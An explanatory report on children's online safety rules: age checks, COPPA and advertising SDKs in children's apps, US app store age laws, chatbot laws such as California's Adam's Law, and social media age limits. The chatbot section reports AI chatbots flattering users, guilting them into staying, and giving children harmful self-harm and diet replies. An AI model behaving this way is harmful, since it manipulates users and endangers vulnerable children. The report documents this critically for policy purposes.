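Age checks may harm children more than adults. Livingstone, Nair and colleagues found that European age assurance often failed to protect children, and that current practice put their rights to privacy and non-discrimination at risk. The British researcher Michael Veale warns that the KIDS Act could impose age checks on harmless services and endanger children in difficult families, according to Meineck (2026), in *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act*. A 14-year-old who needs a parent's help to open an account may have a parent who is absent or abusive. Meineck (2026), in *So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen im EU Kids Act*, also lists Germany's child protection association, parents' groups and the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club among the critics, so opposition to the checks extends beyond companies and privacy campaigners.

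### Starting everyone on the child-safe version

A service can avoid many of these problems by giving everyone the child-safe version until they show they are adults. British regulators already expect a service to apply the Children's Code in this way if it can't establish ages reliably enough, according to Lewis Silkin.

This makes mistakes less harmful. The 45,000 older users in the example would get a calmer feed and a private profile instead of a locked account. A child would gain nothing by entering a false birthday, because a typed date would no longer unlock the adult version. The 10,000 children the method misses could still reach that version, but only if they asked for it and went through the check.

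The approach can't enforce a ban on accounts, however, because children would still have child-safe ones. It also reduces age checks only if adults are content with the child-safe version. If 80% of the 900,000 older users wanted the full service, 720,000 people would still have to prove their age. In *Die Woche, als die EU-Kommission den Kids Act vorlegte*, Meineck (2026) objects that under the EU proposal everyone would count as a minor until they proved otherwise. How much that matters depends on what the child-safe version leaves out. Few adults would show a passport to get autoplay back, but many might show one to read the news or talk to strangers.

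## What must mobile apps and app stores do?

Most apps on a child's phone have no social feed, but even a drawing game or a maths app can pass the child's data to advertisers or sell the child a loot box, a paid prize draw inside a game. An American privacy law restricts the use of young children's data, and a proposed EU law would ban paid loot boxes for minors. Several American states also want app stores to find out which users are children and tell the apps.

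### Third-party code inside an app

Developers build apps partly from software development kits (SDKs), packages of other companies' code that show advertisements, count users, report crashes or send notifications. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) covers 246 SDKs and 99,722 apps.

An SDK runs inside the app, so it can generally read whatever the app can. If a child lets a game use the phone's location, an advertising SDK in the game may also collect the location and send it directly to the advertising company, possibly without the game's developer ever seeing it.

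Advertising companies particularly want the advertising ID, a number that is the same in every app on an Android phone. Suppose a drawing game, a quiz and a racing game all contain an SDK, or package of code, from the same advertising company. Each app sends the same number, so the company can combine the three records into one profile without knowing the child's name. A parent can reset the number, but if the SDK also sends a permanent identifier, the company can connect the new number to the old profile. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) examined 52 SDKs that scan for nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices and found that most linked identifiers in this way. The SDKs appeared in 9,976 apps of all kinds, not specifically children's apps.

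In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission held a toymaker responsible for data that another company's code had collected through its app. The agency brought a case against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. Android users had to turn on location sharing to use the toys' app. According to the complaint, a software development kit (SDK) in the app, called JPush, allowed JPush's developer to collect the children's locations and use them for any purpose, including advertising. The proposed settlement required Apitor to delete the data unless parents consented to its use. Apitor would have to pay $500,000 only if it had misrepresented its finances, according to The Record.

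### What COPPA requires

The FTC brought that case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the detailed requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

COPPA applies to commercial services directed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting these children's data. To decide whether an app is directed at children, the FTC considers its subject, characters, music, advertising and audience. An app that appeals to children but has a mainly older audience can ask users' ages and apply COPPA only to those under 13. It must ask neutrally, without a pre-selected age.

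The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (eCFR) treats device identifiers, precise location, photographs and voice recordings as personal information. The amendments added government and biometric identifiers, such as faceprints.

Before collecting such data, an app must tell a parent what it would collect and get verifiable consent. The parent can sign a form, make a card payment, speak to trained staff by phone or video, or show photo ID for comparison with a picture of their face. An app that does not disclose the data can instead use an email or text message with a further confirmation step.

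The amended rule also requires separate parental consent before an app discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can let a game save a child's progress without letting it send data to advertisers. The app may keep the data only as long as the original purpose requires, and never indefinitely. Its developer must publish a retention policy with a timeframe for deletion. The FTC's commentary calls for consent before companies use children's data to train AI, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

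COPPA does little to restrict feeds. It does not protect teenagers, and it lets an app collect a device identifier without a parent's consent if the app collects nothing else and uses the identifier only for "internal operations", which include personalising content and showing advertisements that match what is on the screen. An app may therefore be able to personalise a young child's videos to some extent without consent, though it is less clear how much viewing history it could attach to the identifier.

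In the largest recent COPPA case, TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*. The government had accused it of letting children under 13 bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection (MediaPost, *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M*, 2026). A month later, a judge refused to approve what appears to be the same settlement, apparently because it would have cancelled an earlier order against TikTok, the feature singled out in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

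### Do children's apps comply?

In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 Android apps from Google's programme for families and found potential COPPA violations in 57% of them. In 2023 Alomar, Reardon and colleagues repeated much of that work with 7,377 child-directed apps for *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*. They ran each app for ten minutes on a phone in California while software tapped the screen at random, and recorded the data that left the phone.

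| Behaviour | 2018 study | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the advertising ID | 59% | 8.8% |
| Sent location coordinates | 3% | 0.1% |
| Failed to encrypt transmissions properly | 40% | Under 1% |

The difference between the samples does not explain the improvement. The newer sample also included apps without Google's family badge, but among the 3,684 apps with the badge, only about 10% sent the advertising ID to a recipient other than Google's analytics service. The 8.8% in the table excludes transmissions by Google's own system services, which sent the ID in 9% of all the apps.

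Between the two studies, Google banned apps from collecting the advertising ID from children and limited children's apps to approved advertising SDKs. Alomar and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these policies. Their study had no comparison group, and the FTC was also bringing cases in those years. Their explanation is still plausible, because developers who ignore Google's rules can lose access to the store, which is a more immediate threat than a federal investigation.

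Many of the remaining problems came from developers setting up SDKs incorrectly. Advertising SDKs often have a setting that marks an app's users as children. Among apps that sent data to Unity, a games and advertising company, 61% used the setting correctly, up from 16.5% in 2018. Of the 24 apps containing Meta's SDK, 20 sent the advertising ID while indicating to Meta that COPPA did not apply.

Parents could not rely on the apps' privacy labels either. Of the 828 apps that sent personal data in at least one version, 491 had no label or an inaccurate one, including 109 whose labels listed no data collection or sharing. In a survey of 53 developers, 64% said privacy settings in SDKs were hard to use. One said they sometimes filled in the label "at random" and then waited for Google's decision.

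Ten minutes of random tapping will miss some behaviour, so the true rates may be higher. The tests also predate the amended rule and covered only Android. Apps that parents install to protect their children have had similar problems. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites an earlier study of Android parental-control apps in which 34% sent personal information without appropriate consent.

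### Purchases, virtual currency and loot boxes

Games often sell virtual currency, which hides the price of what a child buys with it. Suppose 1,000 gems cost €10 and a loot box costs 100 gems. Each box costs €1, but the child sees only the price in gems. If each box has a 2% chance of containing a rare sword, players need 50 boxes on average, or €50, to get one. About 36% of players would still have no sword after buying 50 boxes, and 13% would have none after buying 100.

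The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require games to show the real-money value of their currency. For minors, the currency would be off unless a parent approved it. Games would have to disclose the odds in paid loot boxes and could not offer the boxes to under-18s, Stanciuc reports. The proposal would also stop games from selling minors faster progress or an advantage over other players.

Publishing the odds for loot boxes would help an adult who understands that a 2% chance does not guarantee a win in 50 tries. Few ten-year-olds understand this, so a ban on selling them loot boxes suits them better. Game companies would lose revenue, but children could still play, and a game could still sell an item such as a sword at a stated price if the item gave no advantage in play.

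A store's approval does not reliably show that an app is free of these pressures. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025) examined 20 popular free apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge and noted that Google's review for the badge does not explicitly address deceptive design.

The Digital Fairness Act would also ban advertising based on profiling when it is aimed at minors. The Digital Services Act already bans this on online platforms, but the new ban would apply to any business that targets EU consumers, including the maker of a simple drawing game. Like the ban on loot boxes, it would work only if the business knew, or assumed, that the user was a child.

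### How an age signal works

An age signal could give the app that information without a separate check. For a 13-year-old with a new phone, it would work like this:

1. A parent enters the child's age when setting up the phone.
2. The operating system or app store places the child in an age range, such as 13 to 15.
3. The child downloads a video app, which asks for the age range.
4. The phone or store sends the range, but not the child's name or date of birth.
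5. The app applies the rules for that age, such as a private profile and, in California from January 2027, no personalised feed.

Apple and Google have built channels, called APIs, for sharing users' age information with apps. An app can request an age range through Apple's Declared Age Range tool, and Google offers similar signals through its Play store. Developers in Texas must use four Apple tools or face a $10,000 penalty, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). Apple's tools also let developers report a major change to an app, so that a parent can consent again, and let them learn when a parent has withdrawn consent.

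If an app that was never aimed at children receives an age signal of "under 13", its developer can no longer claim not to know the user's age, and COPPA's duties apply. The FTC has confirmed that getting age information from a reliable third-party platform does not itself count as collecting a child's personal information. In February 2026 it also said it would not enforce the consent requirement against companies that collect children's data only to verify age, provided they follow the rest of the rule, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*.

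A parent's approval of a download would probably not satisfy COPPA by itself. COPPA requires that parents be told what data the app will collect and who will receive it, and a button that only says "approve" does not give them this information.

The signal reveals less than a passport would, but a developer whose app checks it every day can work out a child's birthday from the day the range changes. A dishonest developer also learns which users are children. The ranges are also too broad for some laws. The proposed KIDS Act would allow children to open their own social media accounts at 15, but the range "13 to 15" doesn't show whether a child has reached that age.

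### The American app store laws

Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama require app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, relies on the age entered on the device.

| State | Who establishes age | Parent's consent for each download | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | App store verifies it | Yes | In force since June 2026, during an appeal |
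| Utah | App store verifies it | Yes | Passed in 2025, with main duties due to start in May 2026 |
| Louisiana | App store verifies it | Yes | Passed in 2025, with a start date of July 2026 |
| Alabama | App store verifies it | Yes | Starts January 2027; industry has sued |
| California | User or parent enters it on the device | No | Starts January 2027 |

Texas law requires a minor's account to be linked to a parent's, and the parent must also approve in-app purchases (Biometric Update, *App store age verification law back on in Texas*). A federal judge blocked the law on free speech grounds in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. An appeals court lifted the block, and on 4 June 2026 it said Texas would probably win (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says*). The Supreme Court declined to intervene in July (Stanciuc, 2026,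 *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*).

In Texas, Apple checks ages only for new accounts, according to Tech Times. This spares most adults a check but misses every child who already has an account with a false age. California's law, by contrast, will require existing users to enter their ages too, according to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025).

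California's law requires much less proof of age. It does not require an ID, and a company that makes an honest effort to comply is not liable for mistakes. Otherwise, fines can reach $7,500 per affected child, according to Smalley in *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. Relying on the age entered should work well when a parent sets up a nine-year-old's phone, but it will do little to stop a 14-year-old who sets up a second-hand phone alone and enters an adult's age.

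Requiring consent for every download gives parents more control, but they may not use much of it. A parent who has just received requests for a calculator, a bus timetable and a school app may not read the fourth request before approving it, even if that app lets strangers message the child. Stores could ask for consent only for apps with risky features, but the Texas law requires it for every app.

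None of these laws makes a feed safer by itself. Texas gives developers their own duties, such as rating their apps, but a video app that has a parent's consent can still rank videos by watch time. A child can also often reach the same service through a web browser, without downloading anything.

### Store age ratings

Ratings are supposed to help parents decide which requests to approve. In 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and kept 4+ and 9+. Developers answer questions about an app's content and features, and Apple assigns a rating. Google Play also uses a questionnaire, but displays ratings from regional systems, such as PEGI in much of Europe.

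Apple's newer age ratings fit the legal age limits better, since the old 12+ rating matched neither COPPA's limit of 13 nor the limit of 16 in California's ban on personalised feeds. But a rating applies to the whole app, and two children using the same app can see very different feeds. A parent could not tell from a 13+ rating whether the app will recommend extreme-diet videos to a teenager who lingers on one.

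In Europe, the KIDS Act would regulate app stores as well as the apps they distribute. Under the leaked draft's rule on child-safe versions, a store would presumably have to hide apps rated for adults until it knew the user's age. Social networks would still have to check users' ages themselves, even if the store had already done so.

### Who should check?

Social media companies want app stores to check ages. Meta supported Alabama's law from the start, and X and Snap joined it in a letter to legislators, according to *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026). A Meta representative told a committee, "This is what parents want." Meta's argument has merit, because a parent would rather enter a child's age once than prove it to each app. Meta would also clearly benefit, since it would avoid much of the cost and user anger, and some of the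 blame when a child gets through. The European Commission is already pursuing Meta for failing to keep under-13s off Instagram and Facebook.

Apple and Google opposed the Alabama law, and Apple had lobbied against the Texas one, according to Tech Times' *Apple App Store Use in Texas Begins Mandatory Age Verification* (2026). Their trade group, CCIA, sued Alabama in October 2026 over what it called "a broad censorship regime". A store would have to check the ages of people who only want a weather app, while the companies with the risky features would not check anyone's age. But Apple and Google also earn commission on many in-app purchases, and each request for consent could lose them a sale.

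Smalley lists Google, Meta, Snap and OpenAI among the supporters of California's law, which suggests that Google's objection is not to age signals as such. All four could accept a system that collects an age without requiring proof, which is also the system that costs them least.

Groups outside the industry disagree about how much control the state should require. In *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026), the American Principles Project, a conservative campaign group, welcomed the Texas ruling as a victory for parental rights. Texas Policy Research, in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Texas App Store Law Alive*, objects to state-mandated checks between Texans and digital marketplaces, and to the risks for their data. Privacy advocates mainly want companies to collect less data. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC point out that California's law does not make users upload sensitive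 proof such as a photo of an ID.

The duty to record a child's age can be separated from the duty to make an app safe for children. A phone is a sensible place to record the age because a parent is often present when the child first gets it. But only the app's developer can change the ranking formula, turn off messages from strangers or remove an advertising SDK. A law that regulates only app stores therefore gives Meta most of what it wants without requiring any change to the app the child uses.

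Alabama has not yet set its standards for age checks. Its attorney general has asked the public how to judge age-verification methods, how long app stores should keep the data, and how to stop children from evading the checks without burdening adults. Answers are due by 8 January 2027, a week after the law takes effect.

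## What rules cover AI chatbots used by children?

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to hold a continuing, personal conversation, often in the role of a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Teenagers can use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT in a similar way, so the newest laws also cover many general chatbots.

Chatbots and feeds both adapt to their users, and companies can tune them to hold attention. Chatbots can do this through flattery, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill, cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. After talking to a flattering chatbot, people were less willing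 to repair a quarrel, but they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The participants were adults, and children may be easier to flatter.

Unlike a recommender system, which picks from existing posts, a chatbot writes each reply on the spot. A feed might show a child an extreme-diet video, but a chatbot could write an extreme diet for that child's weight and answer every doubt about it. The conversation is private, so no other user can report it. A child may also come to treat the chatbot as a friend and tell it things that nobody else knows.

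### What teenagers use chatbots for

In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had used one for social purposes, including friendship, emotional support, role play and practising conversation. But 80% of users spent more time with their real friends than with AI companions.

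Surveys by the Pew Research Center are less alarming. In late 2025, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots of any kind, and about three in ten did so daily. Over half had used them for schoolwork, but only 12% had turned to them for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's broader category of social uses probably explains much of the difference between the two organizations' findings.

Campaign groups have tested chatbots by posing as children. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate repeatedly sent ChatGPT a set of 60 requests about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The replies came through a channel meant for software developers, so the figure does not show how ChatGPT would respond to an account registered to a teenager. A month later, ParentsTogether Action reported 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours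 of conversation between Character.AI's chatbots and adults using children's accounts.

Several deaths made chatbots a political issue. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and they agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. His parents say a chatbot guided him to the decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. They are suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, which denies that it caused his death.

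Individual cases can't show how often chatbots put children at risk or how often they help a child in distress. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that nobody knows the full effects of children turning to AI instead of people.

### Why rules for user posts fit chatbots badly

Most online safety law covers content that one user posts and another sees. The child-safety duty in the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store users' content and make it public. A chatbot's private reply is neither a user's post nor public. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, September 2025) describes such chatbots as being in a "regulatory grey zone" under both that act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

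Ofcom said in 2024 that the British act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share material with each other. The act might not cover a child talking alone to a chatbot that does neither. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Britain's design code has less of a gap because its scope doesn't depend on who wrote the content.

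The usual safety tools work poorly for chatbots. A platform can remove a harmful video after the first report and protect everyone who would have seen it later. Deleting one chatbot reply doesn't protect other children, because the chatbot may write something similar to them. To protect them, the company has to change how the chatbot behaves.

### California's two laws

California has gone furthest in regulating chatbot behaviour. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom signed the second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, together with the state's ban on personalised feeds for under-16s. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

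| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 |
| Users who get a child's protections | Those the company knows are minors | Everyone, unless the company determines users' ages |
| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours per day |
| Memory of earlier conversations | No limit | Off by default |
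| Notifications | No limit | Off by default |
| Independent audits | None | Every two years |

Both laws define a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this definition probably includes some general chatbots, whatever their makers call them. Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

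SB 243 requires every companion chatbot to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Adam's Law keeps that duty but replaces SB 243's rules for minors and adds further steps, set out in the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline. It should not alert the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about any alert. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that companies must alert parents, but the enacted text lets them connect the child to a helpline instead.

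That choice is sensible, because detection will produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 150 of every 100,000 teenagers would have such a conversation in a given week. Software that caught 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 135 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Showing a helpline number to a child who doesn't need it does little harm, but a mistaken message to a parent could lead the child to tell nobody. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but they would have to read children's private conversations.

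Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change the defaults on time, memory and notifications. The time limits apply to all conversation alike, so a 17-year-old working on a long coding project will reach them as quickly as one confiding in the chatbot. They apply to each company separately, so a child can switch to another company's chatbot after two hours. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the limits to adults too, which gives it a strong reason to check.

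Turning off a chatbot's memory makes it harder for the chatbot to act like an old friend. It also makes the chatbot a worse tutor, since it can't recall which topics a pupil found difficult last week. The law partly addresses this by letting 16- and 17-year-olds reopen old conversations, as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

### Fourteen behaviours to prevent

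Adam's Law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that a company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when the user is a child. Some concern plainly dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Others concern the relationship. The chatbot should not:

- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express romantic interest in the child
- discourage the child from taking breaks, or from telling an adult about a health or safety worry
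- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praise the child out of proportion to the context.

The phrase "reasonable measures" is an important limit. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, he feared the bill might lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was fair, since a developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly prove that none will ever appear.

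Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and document how it reduces them. Independent audits start later. In the text published by CalMatters, existing chatbots need their first audit by January 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Small companies make some of the most intimate companion apps, so the chatbots that most need an audit may be the last to get one. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

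Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue over many of the duties, but they must show actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress.

The law passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive, while some children's groups wanted it stronger. OpenAI supported the final bill. In a letter to Newsom, it argued that "AI is not social media" because young people use it to learn, create and explore. The surveys support that for most teenagers, but a company that earns more when people chat for longer has much the same incentive as one that runs a feed.

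Other rules will apply alongside Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any public conversational AI service. From January, California will also ban toys with AI chatbots, according to KQED.

### The European proposal

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would require AI companions open to minors, as well as general chatbots, to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

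The AI Act's authorities would supervise these duties. The Act already prohibits some manipulative and exploitative AI, but Roeingh points out that its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

Other European bodies have proposed age limits, though neither proposal is law. The European Parliament wants a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, allowing access from 13 with parental consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The European Commission's expert panel advised against unsupervised use of AI companions by under-13s, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). In Australia, industry codes have required AI companion services to keep children away from sexual and self-harm content since March 2026.

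### The American inquiry and the companies' own limits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies test for harm, how they make money from engagement and what they tell parents. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still be valuable because only the companies know how they measure engagement and what their own tests have found.

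At about the same time, companies began to restrict teenagers' use of chatbots on their own initiative. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents can set hours when a teenager can't use it, turn off its memory, and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI later added software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version with parental controls. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18.

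These measures are voluntary, so a company can relax them when public attention moves on. Character.AI's is the most drastic, and it may leave a child who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year feeling that they have lost a friend. Losing a favourite feed doesn't have this effect, because the child can find similar videos elsewhere.

### A design code for AI

The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025, tries to extend age-appropriate design to all kinds of AI. Like Britain's code for online services, it asks companies to look for risks to children before launch. It is voluntary, but 5Rights hopes regulators will build on it.

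The code sets out nine stages for an AI system: preparation, intentions, data, development, deployment, monitoring, transparency, user reports and redress, and retirement. At each stage, people with the right skills and authority must carry out specified actions. The system must also meet nine criteria, such as being safe, fair and suited to a child's development. For example, a team working on a companion chatbot might have to consider at the intentions stage whether it should present itself as a friend, and at the retirement stage how to withdraw it without hurting children who have grown attached to it.

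The nine stages cover more than filtering replies, since many of the important choices come before the chatbot writes anything. But the process depends on the quality of its tests, and a team can complete every stage and still not know whether its chatbot makes children dependent.

### What could a regulator measure?

Roeingh asks when engagement becomes dependency, and how a company can test for harm that may emerge only over time. Several measures would help answer these questions, but none is enough alone.

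| Measure | What it might reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | Heavy use | Counts homework and confiding alike |
| Use after midnight | Lost sleep | The child may be awake for another reason |
| Replies that try to stop a child leaving | Pressure to stay | Misses a child who never tries to leave |
| Amount of praise | Flattery | Some praise is deserved |
| A questionnaire about being unable to stop | Compulsive use | Relies on the child's honesty and insight |

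The third measure is promising because a tester can count such replies without knowing anything about the child. In a 2025 study of popular companion apps, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that more than a third of replies to a user's goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt. In their experiments, such replies kept adults chatting longer.

Flattery is harder to define. A draft of Adam's Law described "sycophantic" replies as those that validate users mainly to increase engagement, or that mainly have that effect. To apply this definition, an auditor would have needed to know why the chatbot gave a compliment or what the user did next. The final law's only test is whether praise is disproportionate to the context. An auditor can judge that from the conversation, though two auditors may disagree.

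Much of California's list works this way because it concerns what the chatbot writes. The European test concerns a likely effect on the child, which is closer to the harm but much harder to observe. Suppose two 15-year-olds each chat for 90 minutes a day. One is writing a fantasy novel, while the other has stopped answering friends' messages. A chatbot could avoid all 14 behaviours on California's list with both children, and the second child might still be in trouble.

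Short tests will miss some dangerous chatbot behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testers could therefore simulate teenagers talking to a chatbot for weeks, with its memory on and off, and count the behaviours on California's list. To learn whether those behaviours lead to dependency, researchers would also have to follow real teenagers, with their consent, and ask about their sleep, their friendships and whether they can stop using the chatbot.

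## Should children be kept off social media instead?

A minimum-age law bars children under a set age from holding accounts on certain services. Some supporters see it as an alternative to safer design, and others as a stopgap until companies make their services safe. Australia adopted such a law first, and several European governments have tried to follow.

| Place | Age for an independent account | Status in early December 2026 |
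|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | In force since 10 December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | Announced in June 2026; planned for spring 2027 |
| France | 15 | Constitutional Council blocked it in August 2026; government has made a new proposal |
| European Union | 15 | Proposed in September 2026 |

### Australia's limit

Australian law requires certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. Neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty. Each company must work out whether the law covers its service, and a court settles any dispute. Before the law took effect, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, named ten services it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

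Companies have since removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today. The eSafety Commissioner's March 2026 compliance update, *Social media minimum age*, still found major gaps and poor practices. In September Parliament doubled the maximum fine to AU$99 million.

The best evidence on what changed for children comes from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation. Researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one of each child's parents, shortly before the limit began and again in March and April 2026.

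| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on any of the ten services | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used any of the ten in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most others their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who did not know that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
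| Parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |

About 52 of every 100 children had an account before the limit, and 37 of them still had one afterwards. Thirteen had lost or given up all their accounts. Ten of those 13 kept using the services without an account, which the law allows, and only three had stopped. The 4.7 million removals are consistent with these modest changes because one child can have several accounts, including some they no longer use.

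Children rarely needed much cunning to stay. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% used a VPN, software that can make a phone appear to be in another country. (Children could give more than one reason.)

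Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being did not change. Nearly two-thirds of the children said the limit had not affected them, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before it began, 43.8% had expected a negative effect. Some of those affected found it harder to keep in touch, and others felt less pressure to be online.

These results are weak evidence of what a well-enforced limit would do, since most children with accounts kept them. The evaluation also has no comparison group. Its first survey continued into the start of the summer holidays, and the second took place in term time, so some of the rise in messaging could be seasonal. The eSafety Commissioner considers it too early to judge the policy.

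Other figures suggest the law is less effective. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports research in which 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds could still get into accounts on major platforms. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, cites a study that put circumvention as high as 85%. The figures probably differ because the studies covered children of different ages and counted different things. For example, a 10-year-old who watches YouTube without logging in is using a restricted service but is not evading the law.

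Watching without an account has mixed effects on safety. The service has less history to build a feed from, and strangers cannot message the child. But the service may be unable to identify the viewer as a child, and so cannot apply a teenager's default settings. A 14-year-old whose account lists their age as 18 may be less safe than one watching without an account.

Australia is pursuing other measures alongside its age limit. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for a digital duty of care, and it has since threatened large fines for companies that breach it. It has also consulted on making services prompt users to switch ranking off. Both measures would cover 16- and 17-year-olds, who are too old for the age limit to apply to them.

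### Britain, France and the European Union

Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced on 15 June 2026 that Britain would bar under-16s from major social media platforms, with a start planned for spring 2027, according to The Online Citizen's *Amnesty criticises UK under-16 social media ban, urges regulation of platforms instead* (2026). The power to do so comes from the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law in April. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the government had agreed, under pressure from the House of Lords, to restrict within 15 months either under-16s' access or the features available to them. Ministers could therefore have chosen to restrict features rather than access.

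The French parliament went further and passed a law against access for under-15s. It would have applied to new accounts from September 2026 and to existing ones from January 2027. Opposition members of parliament referred it to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect. In Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), the judges accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limiting their access. They struck the ban down because of the way parliament had written it:

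- It covered almost any platform where users connect, share and discover content, whatever its features, dangers or protections. It could have barred children from hobby forums, collaborative games and networks linked to school activities, even where nobody had established a risk.
- It took no account of a child's age within the group, maturity or family situation, and gave informed parents no way to lift or narrow the ban.
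- It would have made everyone prove their age, adults included, without any legal safeguards for their privacy.

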